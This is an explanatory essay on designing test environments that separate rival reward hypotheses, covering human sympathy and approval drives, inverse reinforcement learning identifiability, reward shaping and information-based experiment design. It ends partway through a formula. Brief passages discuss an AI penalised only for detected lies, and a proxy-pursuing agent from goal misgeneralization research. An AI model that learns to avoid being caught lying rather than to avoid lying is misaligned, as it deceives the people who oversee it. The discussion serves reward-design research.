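# Designing test environments that discriminate between rival reward hypotheses

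## What are rival reward hypotheses, and why does telling them apart need a designed environment?

A reward hypothesis is a proposal about what an agent finds rewarding, made to explain something the agent does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Two reward hypotheses are rivals when each would explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman sees a friend drop a heavy box on his foot and runs over to help. She may find his pain unpleasant and want it to stop, or she may want him to think well of her. Either motive would explain why she ran over, so we can't tell which one she had just by watching her do it.

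The two drives are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because their rewards tend to arrive together, since the person who gets help usually feels better and usually knows whom to thank. To learn which drive is at work, an observer has to find or build a situation where one reward comes without the other, such as one where the friend will never learn who helped him. A discriminating environment is a situation in which agents with different candidate rewards behave measurably differently. The search for such environments draws on the statistical theory of experimental design, on methods that infer an agent's reward by placing it in situations chosen to be informative, and on algorithms that generate simulated worlds automatically.

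The same difficulty arises with honesty. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. The two penalties differ only when a lie can go unnoticed.

### Rewards, levels and regret

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze. The environment is everything outside the mouse that determines what it can observe, what it can do and what happens as a result. Many environments are adjustable, and each configuration, such as one layout of walls and cheese, is called a level. The mouse's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each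 situation. The reward function assigns a number to each step, based on where the mouse was, what it did and where it ended up. One reward function might reward reaching the cheese and another reaching the top-left corner, and the same maze can be used with either.

A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\big]$$

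Here π is the policy, θ is the level, R is the reward function, and s and a are the situation and action at the step shown by the small number. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and E is an average over chance events. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, once, the discount is 0.9, and the mouse reaches the cheese on its fifth move. Steps are counted from zero, so the fifth move is step 4 and the return is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.66.

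Regret is the shortfall against the best possible policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If five moves is the fastest route, a mouse that takes it has no regret under the cheese reward. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets no cheese, so its regret under that reward is the full 0.66. Under the corner reward, the same mouse may have no regret. Regret is therefore a useful measure of how much two rewards disagree. If the best policy for one has a large regret under the other, the best behaviour differs between them.

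Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a related idea to classify levels. They treat one reward as the true goal and the other as a proxy that mostly leads to the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that wants the corner does as well as one that wants the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the level is distinguishing.

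The definition is deliberately one-sided, because its purpose is to determine whether training in a level would discourage pursuit of the proxy. Someone weighing two explanations of behaviour has to check both directions. Suppose a helper can give money openly or anonymously, at the same cost and with the same benefit to the recipient. A helper who cares only about the recipient's relief has no preference between the two, while a helper who cares only about thanks gives openly. Every policy that is best for thanks is therefore also best for relief, but not every policy that is best for relief is best for thanks. An anonymous gift rules out the hypothesis that the helper cares only about thanks. An open gift fits both hypotheses, and if the indifferent helper picks at random, seeing one only doubles the odds in favour of thanks. How much we can learn from an environment may therefore depend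 on what the agent does in it.

### Where the two helping drives might come from

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, has a detailed theory of human social drives. He studies these drives because he wants to know what reward function to write for a future AI that learns as brains do. People are evidence that some reward functions produce agents who at least sometimes care about others.

The theory starts from a division of the brain into two subsystems, which Byrnes (2024) set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns its contents within a lifetime. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares this subsystem to an artificial neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits and supplies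 the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain. Cheese is not a reward, though eating it will probably cause reward signals in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a circuit in the steering subsystem that causes such signals, and he thinks people have dozens. A desire, such as the wish for a nap or for world peace, is a learned concept that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. Desires last only while they track a real pattern in the rewards.

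Drives and desires can also conflict. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward function would score the experience highly. An experimenter who watches behaviour mostly sees the effects of learned desires, and sees the reward that shaped them only indirectly.

Social drives are especially puzzling. An acquaintance's remark that seems to imply you are stupid stings, even though genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent her or the remark. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, nevertheless argues that the wish to be liked and admired must rest on an innate circuit. Children crave admiration very early, even when it gains them nothing. Adults would be more pleased to learn that a film star secretly thinks highly of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do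 more for them. These everyday observations make an innate drive plausible but don't show how it works.

In his proposed mechanism, inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact and switch on a signal that amounts to "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, that signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the brain represents at that moment is then likely to be one it associates with the other person. Predictors that learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure respond to that feeling, so the steering subsystem receives an indication that this person seems to feel good or bad. An internal friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other's pleasure causes positive or negative reward. Bodily arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake with this person, scales that reward up or down.

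Byrnes sorts the occasions on which this circuit fires by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. These distinctions give four streams of reward, which he explains most plainly in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
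| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when my friend seems happy and bad when my friend seems to suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when my friend has good feelings about me and bad when the feelings are bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when my enemy seems to suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset my enemy, so I want to pick fights |

The two friendly streams share a circuit because of when it triggers. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone making eye contact with me is very likely thinking about me. A reward for a friend's pleasure therefore often becomes a reward for the friend's pleasure in me. The mix can still differ between people. Byrnes suggests that someone who reacts reliably to eye contact but hardly reacts to a voice across the room will end up with a strong wish for admiration and comparatively little compassion.

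If he is right, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward both operate in most people, so asking which one explains a helpful act is partly asking how much each contributed. In a simulation, a programmer can separate them by giving one agent only Sympathy Reward and another only Approval Reward.

In a comment under *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives an example in which sympathy and the desire for approval lead to the same behaviour. Alice helps Bob, and later Bob helps Alice. If sympathy motivates Bob, her help has made him see her as more of a friend, so her happiness matters more to him. If the desire for approval motivates him, he dislikes the thought that Alice will end up worse off for having dealt with him and will associate that feeling with him.

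### Why sympathy can look like indifference

A sympathetic onlooker finds a friend's suffering unpleasant, and can end the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away and thinking about something else. Byrnes adds that the onlooker can see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or find reasons to believe he is fine. Byrnes asks why people don't always avoid the feeling in these ways. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate. He also cites anxiety, which can keep attention on the sufferer, and other social drives such as love.

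Research on animals supports the general point, though not his particular circuit. The commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* notes that another animal's distress can promote avoidance as well as care, and that sharing the distress doesn't by itself lead to help.

A sympathetic agent may therefore not be a more reliable helper than an approval-seeking one, because it may leave when leaving is easy. In Byrnes's sense of sympathy, the agent's reward depends on how its friend seems to be doing, and the agent can choose where to look. If the reward depended on how the friend was actually doing, the agent would gain nothing by looking away. An approval-seeking agent has a reason to stay as long as someone who matters to it is watching.

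Removing the audience may not separate the drives either, because in his account people can get a reward merely by thinking. Someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the reward then. *Reward Function Design* applies the same idea to admiration, saying that imagining friends have learned of a good deed brings a faint version of the reward for their actually learning of it. A person with a strong approval drive might therefore help in complete secrecy. The anonymous gift ruled out a simple wish for thanks, but it does not rule out this subtler drive. It is disputed whether the drive would still restrain an agent with overwhelming power over everyone else.

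### A hypothesis with competitors

None of this is established neuroscience. Byrnes calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", though he is much more confident in the division into learning and steering subsystems. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain compassion, blame-avoidance and norm-following, but he grants that there could equally have been "two or three or seven" circuits. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that the theory needs experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring.

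In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) hypothesise that people have a fundamental drive to understand others and to be understood by them, even when they gain nothing else from it. In their simulations, agents preferred social interaction when rewarded for reciprocal understanding, but not when driven by curiosity alone. A wish to be understood and a wish for approval will often produce the same behaviour, since both make another person's attention rewarding. The two should lead to different behaviour when the only way to be understood is to reveal something unflattering.

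Other research puts more weight on learning. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that watching others respond with high or low empathy changed people's own empathy ratings and their neural responses to other people's pain. Byrnes's theory can accommodate some of this because it also gives learning a large role. But the finding makes it harder to infer the strength of an innate drive from a person's behaviour, since two people with the same drives may have learned from different people.

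Another, older and simpler idea is that people mostly seek prestige, and that kindness is one way to get it. Byrnes agrees that prestige is a real and sometimes very important motive, but thinks it explains less than the idea's supporters believe.

Animal studies face similar rival hypotheses. The review *Animal empathy reconsidered* describes a hungry rat that frees a trapped cagemate before going for chocolate, and then shares the chocolate. The review raises two possible explanations, empathy and a selfish desire for social contact. The introduction to *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* distinguishes three possible motives for helping: relief of the helper's own tension, social reward from the animal it helped, and a "warm glow" from the act of helping.

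Byrnes suggests another explanation that doesn't require empathy. Perhaps rats make a particular squeak when they are happy, and hearing it is innately rewarding. Blocking sound between the two rats would help test this idea, but the helper would also lose other information about how its cagemate was doing.

Byrnes is sceptical that psychological experiments can settle much at this stage. He expects that any result would be easy to explain, because the hypotheses are hazy and many steps lie between the question and the measurement. He adds that an experiment can favour one hypothesis only over another, and that he seldom has two plausible ones. This objection is strong against loosely worded rivals. Writing each rival as a reward function partly answers it, since anyone can then run the agents and see what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the data. This doesn't address his further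 worry that nobody knows what a human participant is thinking about when the cue appears.

### Two uses of a discriminating environment

Researchers use discriminating environments in two ways, which differ in what they know at the start. In the forward use, they know the candidate rewards because they wrote them. They train agents on each candidate, place the agents in the same environment and compare the results with the recorded behavior of people or animals there. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They found that agents with a reputation reward, like groups of people, cooperated when identifiable and failed to when anonymous, though they allow that other models might fit as well.

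The forward use needs an environment that people can play in and agents can learn in. It also assumes that the simulated agent turns reward into behaviour in roughly the way a person does. If the agent learns differently, a mismatch with the human record may be evidence against the learning algorithm rather than the drive.

In the inverse use, the reward is unknown, and an observer infers it by choosing a situation and watching what the agent does. When a computer does the inference, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. People do it informally all the time, and *Social drives 1* gives an example. Bob is suffering, but Alice does nothing because she doesn't know, or because she is out of the country and can't help. An observer can't learn from this how much sympathy she has for him, since she would have done nothing in any case. If she were in a room with Bob, the observer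 could learn something about her sympathy from her response.

However, the room that separates strong sympathy from weak sympathy does little to separate sympathy from a wish for approval, because Bob and everyone else can see her. So an environment can discriminate well between one pair of hypotheses but hardly at all between another.

### Training and test environments

Both uses involve two environments that are easy to confuse: a training environment, where an agent learns under a reward, and a test environment, where an observer then watches its behaviour. For example, a mouse might be rewarded for reaching cheese in training mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the corner everywhere can still count as approximately optimal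 for the cheese. If the mouse learns that policy and is then tested in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it runs to the corner, and the observer wrongly concludes that it was trained with a reward for reaching corners.

The training environment may therefore need designing as well as the test environment. Suppose two simulated helpers are trained, one with a sympathy reward and one with an approval reward, and the person they help always sees who did it. Both can learn the same habit of helping. A test that lets them help anonymously may then find no difference between them, or a difference caused more by accidents of training than by the rewards. If their training had included some unseen helping, the two rewards could have taught them different things. Experimenters do not have this control over people, whose training environment is their entire upbringing.

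The line between training and testing is also blurred for people. Byrnes holds that reward signals keep updating human desires into adulthood, so a long enough test is itself further training. This could help distinguish the hypotheses. If a person's habit of helping strangers depends only on approval, it should weaken over many rounds without any, whereas a habit that depends on sympathy should persist as long as the strangers visibly feel better. Imagined approval could sustain the approval-based habit for a while, and we can't predict from the theory how long.

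## Which reward functions can no environment separate, and which can a change of environment separate?

An environment can discriminate between two reward hypotheses only if they are distinct. A penalty for lying may not be distinct from a penalty for getting caught lying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that they are the same, because the AI can be penalized only when it gets caught.

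Two descriptions of a reward are rivals only if they assign different numbers to something that can happen. Suppose an AI tells ten lies and a detector catches six. The code returns −1 for those six and 0 for the other four, whether the programmer calls this a penalty for lying or a penalty for detected lies. Both names describe the same function, so no experiment can show which is right. In a simulation, however, the programmer may be able to check every statement against the simulated world and penalise all ten lies. That would be a different function, because it returns −1 for the four lies the detector missed.

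A change of environment can separate Sympathy Reward from Approval Reward, because only Sympathy Reward responds when a friend feels better without thinking about the helper. No environment can separate a reward for a friend's relief from a reward for his apparent relief if the brain can detect only the appearance of relief.

Passing the test isn't enough, though. Some reward functions assign different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

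### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Adding 5 to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy's return rises by the same amount, 5/(1−γ). *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats such differences as a choice of units. An agent will behave the same whether four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

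Both changes have to apply to the whole reward function. Doubling only the approval term makes approval matter more relative to sympathy, which can change behaviour. The agent must also keep receiving the constant after the task ends. If it gets 5 per step only until it frees a trapped companion, it has a reason not to free the companion.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

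$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are best. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor. The additions cancel because, after discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Over an endless sequence of steps, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's choices can't affect that.

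Suppose a woman is across the room from a friend in pain. She can walk over in one step and relieve him in the next, which ends the episode. The discount is 0.9 and her only reward is 1 for relieving him, so her return is 0.9. If we give being beside him a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0, she earns 0.45 for walking over and 0.5 for relieving him. The 0.5 is worth 0.45 after discounting, so her return is still 0.9. If she walks over and then leaves without helping, she gains 0.45 and loses 0.5 a step later, which is also worth 0.45 after discounting, so her return is 0.

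We might describe the second version of her as someone who enjoys going to people in pain, hates leaving them, and gets only half as much pleasure from relieving them. No rearrangement of the room, the friend or the available help would make her best course of action differ from the first version's, even though this sounds like a different personality.

Without the loss on leaving, she could collect 0.45 again and again by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to added rewards that lack this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

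### It matters what the reward depends on

The shaping result holds for rewards on transitions, which can depend on the state an action leads to. Many theorems use a simpler kind of reward that depends only on the current state and the action. Within one environment the simpler kind is general enough, because we can average a transition reward over the states an action might lead to. The two kinds behave differently when the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of each action leading to each state) change.

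An invented example with two rooms shows this. In each round an agent is either beside its friend or in the next room, and it chooses where to be in the next round. Consider three rewards:

- Company pays 1 for every round that begins beside the friend.
- Choice pays 0.5 whenever the agent chooses the friend's room, wherever it ends up.
- Arrival pays 0.5 whenever the agent ends the round in the friend's room, whatever it chose.

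We assume the agent is somewhat random, and that its odds of choosing the friend's room are e raised to the power of that option's advantage. With a discount of 0.5, a Company agent gains 1 in the next round by choosing the friend's room, which is worth 0.5 now. Agents with the other two rewards gain 0.5 at once and nothing later. The advantage is 0.5 for all three, so each chooses the friend's room 62% of the time, and no amount of observation would tell them apart.

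Two changes to the environment break the tie. The first raises the discount to 0.9. If the discount reflects the chance that the game continues, an experimenter can do this by making the game less likely to stop after each round. The second makes the doors unreliable, so the agent reaches the room it chose only 60% of the time. The table gives the share of rounds in which each agent would choose the friend's room.

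| Reward | Discount 0.5, reliable doors | Discount 0.9, reliable doors | Discount 0.5, unreliable doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 62% | 71% | 52% |
| Choice | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Arrival | 62% | 62% | 52% |

The reward functions Company and Arrival differ only by a shaping term whose potential is 1 when the agent is beside the friend. At a discount of 0.5, no change to the doors can separate them, but changing the discount can. A third reward function, Choice, depends only on the state and the action. It matches a shaped version of Company when the doors are reliable, but making them unreliable breaks the match and separates Choice from Company.

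Choice also differs from Arrival in rewarding the attempt rather than the success. A "warm glow" from the act of helping differs in the same way from a reward for the recipient's relief. Suppose helping works half the time. A reward of 1 for each attempt then has the same average as a reward of 2 for each success, and if each attempt also carries a penalty of 0.5, both kinds of agent help. If the success rate falls to 10%, an attempt is still worth 1 to the first agent but only 0.2 to the second, which stops helping because the penalty is now larger than the expected reward.

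*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) calls this ambiguity S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. The paper proves that S′-redistribution and shaping are the only ambiguities that remain when we know a somewhat random agent's complete policy in one environment and how random the agent is.

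They also show that a reward function that perfectly fits an agent's behaviour in one environment can still predict badly in another, even if the change looks small. For any two environments, and any numbers assigned to the actions whose consequences differ between them, some reward function fits the agent's behaviour in the first environment perfectly and gives those actions exactly those average rewards in the second. This result depends on allowing rewards on transitions.

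### How a second environment can reveal the reward

For rewards on states and actions, we can calculate how much a second environment helps separate them, but only if the agent is somewhat random in a known way. Such an agent takes better actions more often, so its behaviour shows how strongly it prefers them, whereas an agent that always takes the best action shows only which action it prefers. The standard model is an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

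Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that could produce a given policy π in such an agent. Pick any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how much the agent expects to gain from there on. Exactly one reward function then fits:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ measures how random the agent is, and T gives the probability of each next state. Because v can be anything, one number per state remains unknown. In the two-room example, the reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of room and choice. The policy gives only two, the probability of choosing the friend's room from each room, so two remain unknown.

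Recent work confirms and extends this result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences in value between actions, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues, and stresses that the problem lies in the model rather than in any estimation method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. With the dynamics and the starting distribution fixed, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to events that never occur.

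A second environment can supply the missing numbers, provided the agent has the same reward in both. To see how, suppose we watch the agent in the two rooms at discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, and some wrong reward fits both times. It must differ from the true reward by shaping at 0.5, with some potential Φ, and also by shaping at 0.9, with some potential Ψ. The two differences have to be equal:

$$0.5\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=0.9\,\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$$

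This must hold for every starting room s and every next room s′. Changing only s shows that the gap in potential between the two rooms is the same for Φ and Ψ. Changing only s′ shows that 0.5 times Φ's gap equals 0.9 times Ψ's gap. Both can be true only if the gap is zero. Each potential is then the same in both rooms, so the wrong reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version, that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their discounts or dynamics differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition that a computer can check to decide whether they do. With n states, there are 2n unknown values, one for each state in each environment. Since the reward is the same in both environments, every pairing of a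 state and an action gives one equation linking the unknowns. We can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. The two rooms give four equations, of which three must be independent. Three are independent with discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, but only two would be if we watched the agent twice at the same discount.

The condition often holds without careful design. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all 100 trials. They also recovered the reward using two versions of a 100-square grid that differed in how often the agent's moves went astray.

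But an experiment can meet the condition and still be impractical. If we compared the two rooms at discounts of 0.5 and 0.51, the equations would still have a unique solution up to a constant, but the Company and Choice agents would differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, which would take hundreds of thousands of choices to detect. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can become large errors in the reward. The theorems also assume that the agent adapts fully to each environment. A person who carries a habit from one room to the next would violate that assumption.

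In social settings, the environment includes the other person's reactions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a follower who responds to another player, and shows that watching one fixed pair of policies can leave the follower's exact reward undetermined. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses as the true one. This suggests that an experimenter studying helpers could vary how the recipient reacts, for example by having him sometimes thank the helper and sometimes ignore her.

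### What an experimenter with full control could learn

Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter can learn by deciding where every action leads. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states. One environment can include many such choices, so each environment halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

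The experimenter next offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay where it is or accept some chance of going to the worst state and otherwise go to the best. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter learns where that state lies between the two extremes. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to place every state to within a hundredth of the full range.

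The result sets the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, so the original units and zero point are still unknown. A somewhat random agent would reveal the units, but only if the experimenter knew how random it was, because doubling every reward changes its behavior in the same way as halving the randomness.

No experiment can rule out the hypothesis that an agent's reward is the same everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent between all policies, so it could happen to behave exactly like an agent that has preferences. Amin and Singh exclude this case from their definition of success, which seems reasonable for an agent that behaves consistently across many environments.

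They concede that complete control is unrealistic and also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less than x. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is also rewarding.

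*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives a similar example with three goals. The agent always walks to the nearest one, so an observer who watches it in a single maze never learns about the other two, however long they watch, but learns about all three when the maze is changed.

### When no number of environments is enough

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the full reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. This is true even if the variable changes differently in each environment and affects the rest of the state. For example, suppose a friend's mood rises and falls by itself, and an agent gets a bonus whenever the friend is cheerful. The agent can't influence the mood, so every policy earns the same total bonus, and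 the bonus never affects what the agent does.

An agent's behavior gives no evidence of how much the agent cares about something it can't influence, no matter how many environments the experimenter arranges.

An observer may be able to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent around. After they had observed agents under four wind patterns, a fifth added no information about the reward. The reward they inferred was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved correctly under new wind patterns. They show that predictions carry over to a new environment exactly when watching the agent there would add no information about its reward.

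Another remedy is to consider fewer rewards. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, the company couldn't influence its productivity shocks. The model had 400 states, so full recovery required 799 independent equations, but there were only 552. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and new investment. With only three weights to find, they recovered the reward exactly.

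If a helper's reward is a weighted sum of sympathy and approval, an experimenter testing one against the other has only two weights to find. But the answer depends on which motives the experimenter lists. If the helper actually wants to be understood, the method can still assign weights to sympathy and approval, and they will be misleading.

### Does it matter if two rewards are inseparable?

Inseparable rewards may be harmless. Amin and Singh hold that two rewards with the same best policies in every environment are not really different. Skalse and colleagues claim only that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data would serve the intended purpose equally well. If we only want to know whether the woman will help her friend, we don't need to know how much of her pleasure comes from walking over to him.

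This is convincing for agents that have already found the best policy, but real learners often haven't. Skalse and colleagues note that when reinforcement learning stops short of the best policy, how a reward ranks the other policies can matter. Two rewards can have the same best policy in an environment but different second-best policies, so a learner that settles for second best will behave differently under each.

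Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking, but it can still change how an agent learns. If the woman across the room has never helped anyone, the original reward gives her nothing until she happens to walk over and relieve her friend. With a potential of 0.5 beside him, she gets 0.45 for the first step, so she may learn to help much sooner.

If the potential is −0.5 instead, walking over gives her a reward of −0.45 and relieving him gives her 1.5, so her return for doing both is still 0.9. But she may find walking over so unpleasant that she gives up before discovering how good it feels to relieve him. Helping is the best policy under all three rewards, but in a short life she might learn it under only one or two of them.

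Watching agents while they learn, rather than after they have finished, may still not separate such rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes exactly the same updates as a learner without shaping that takes its initial estimates of each action's value from the potential. For a broad class of learners, the two behave identically throughout learning.

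A child who readily approaches people in pain may have an inborn reward for approaching them or an inborn expectation that approaching them will turn out well. In a simulation, the programmer can hold starting expectations equal while comparing rewards, but nobody can do that with a child.

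## How can an environment be scored for how well it discriminates?

Two rewards can lead to different behaviour and still be hard to tell apart, because the difference may be too small to detect in the number of trials an experimenter can run. Someone choosing between environments therefore needs to predict which will be the most informative. Statisticians call this problem optimal design for model discrimination. A model, in this sense, is anything that gives the probability of each result in each environment. A reward hypothesis becomes a model once we add an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into behaviour.

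Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, count Hunter and Reiner (1965) and Box and Hill (1967) among the earliest work on the problem. Hunter and Reiner's rule for two models is to run the next experiment at the setting x where their predictions, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, are furthest apart:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,[\hat y_1(x)-\hat y_2(x)]^2$$

This rule compares only two models at a time and takes no account of how uncertain each prediction is. Box and Hill instead asked how much an experiment should reduce our uncertainty about which model is right. That quantity is the expected information gain, also called the mutual information between the model and the data. Hainy, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, describe it as the most popular criterion for telling models apart. For an environment d it is

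$$I(d)=\sum_m p(m)\sum_y p(y|m,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(y|m,d)}{p(y|d)}$$

Here m is a hypothesis and p(m) is its probability before the experiment. y is the result, and p(y|d) is its probability averaged over the hypotheses. The units are bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely hypotheses.

When the result is yes or no, the formula simplifies. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which measures how unpredictable an event of probability p is. The information gain is then h of the average prediction, minus the average of h over the separate predictions. This is our uncertainty about what the agent will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew its drive.

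### Three drives in four situations

Suppose a person is in distress and an agent is in a position to help. There are three hypotheses about what drives the agent:

- W rewards the other person's welfare.
- A rewards approval.
- D rewards relief from the distress the agent perceives. Leaving brings that relief as well as helping does, so D resembles Byrnes's Sympathy Reward.

The agent helps 90% of the time when its drive favours helping and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The experimenter decides whether anyone is watching and whether the agent can leave. If the three drives are equally likely at the start, the four possible situations score as follows.

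| Situation | W helps | A helps | D helps | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, no exit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Unwatched, no exit | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.48 bits |
| Watched, with an exit | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.48 bits |
| Unwatched, with an exit | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.48 bits |

We can check the last row by averaging the three predictions, which gives a 36.7% chance of help, and h(0.367) is 0.948. If we knew the drive, the remaining uncertainty would be h(0.9) or h(0.1), both 0.469. The difference is 0.479 bits.

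Identifying one drive out of three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of information. With agents this erratic, no yes-or-no test can provide more than 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, so the experimenter will need at least three tests.

The best second test depends on the result of the first. Suppose the agent is unwatched, has an exit and doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the probability of W falls to 5% and those of A and D rise to 47% each. Repeating the test would yield only 0.12 bits, because A and D predict the same behavior there. Either of the other two informative situations separates A from D and would yield 0.53 bits.

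If the agent helps, the probability of W rises to 82% and those of A and D fall to 9% each. The main doubt is then whether the help was a fluke, so the best next test is a repeat of the first, which is expected to yield 0.33 bits, against 0.19 for either alternative. Choosing the second test after seeing the first result yields an expected 0.94 bits from the two together, against 0.89 for the best pair fixed in advance, so flexibility helps only a little in such a small problem.

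The three informative situations tie only because we want to know which of the three drives the agent has. If we only want to know whether it has W, the unwatched situation with an exit still gives 0.48 bits, but the other two give about 0.13 bits each, because each fails to distinguish W from one of its rivals.

Hainy and colleagues mostly use a different score, the misclassification rate, which is the chance that our best guess after the experiment will be wrong. In the example, this chance is 67% at the start and 40% after any one of the three informative tests. The misclassification rate is easier to grasp than bits, but a useful test can leave it unchanged. Suppose we are already 95% sure that the drive is W rather than A, and we leave the agent unwatched. Even if the agent doesn't help, W remains the better guess at 68%, so the test can't improve our guess. It would still provide 0.12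 bits of information, and several such tests could change our minds.

### What a small difference costs

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a set of results favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of those results under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 20 makes the odds 20 to 1. The logarithms of Bayes factors add up over independent trials. If the agent really helps with probability p, and the rival hypothesis predicts q, each trial adds on average

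$$K(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

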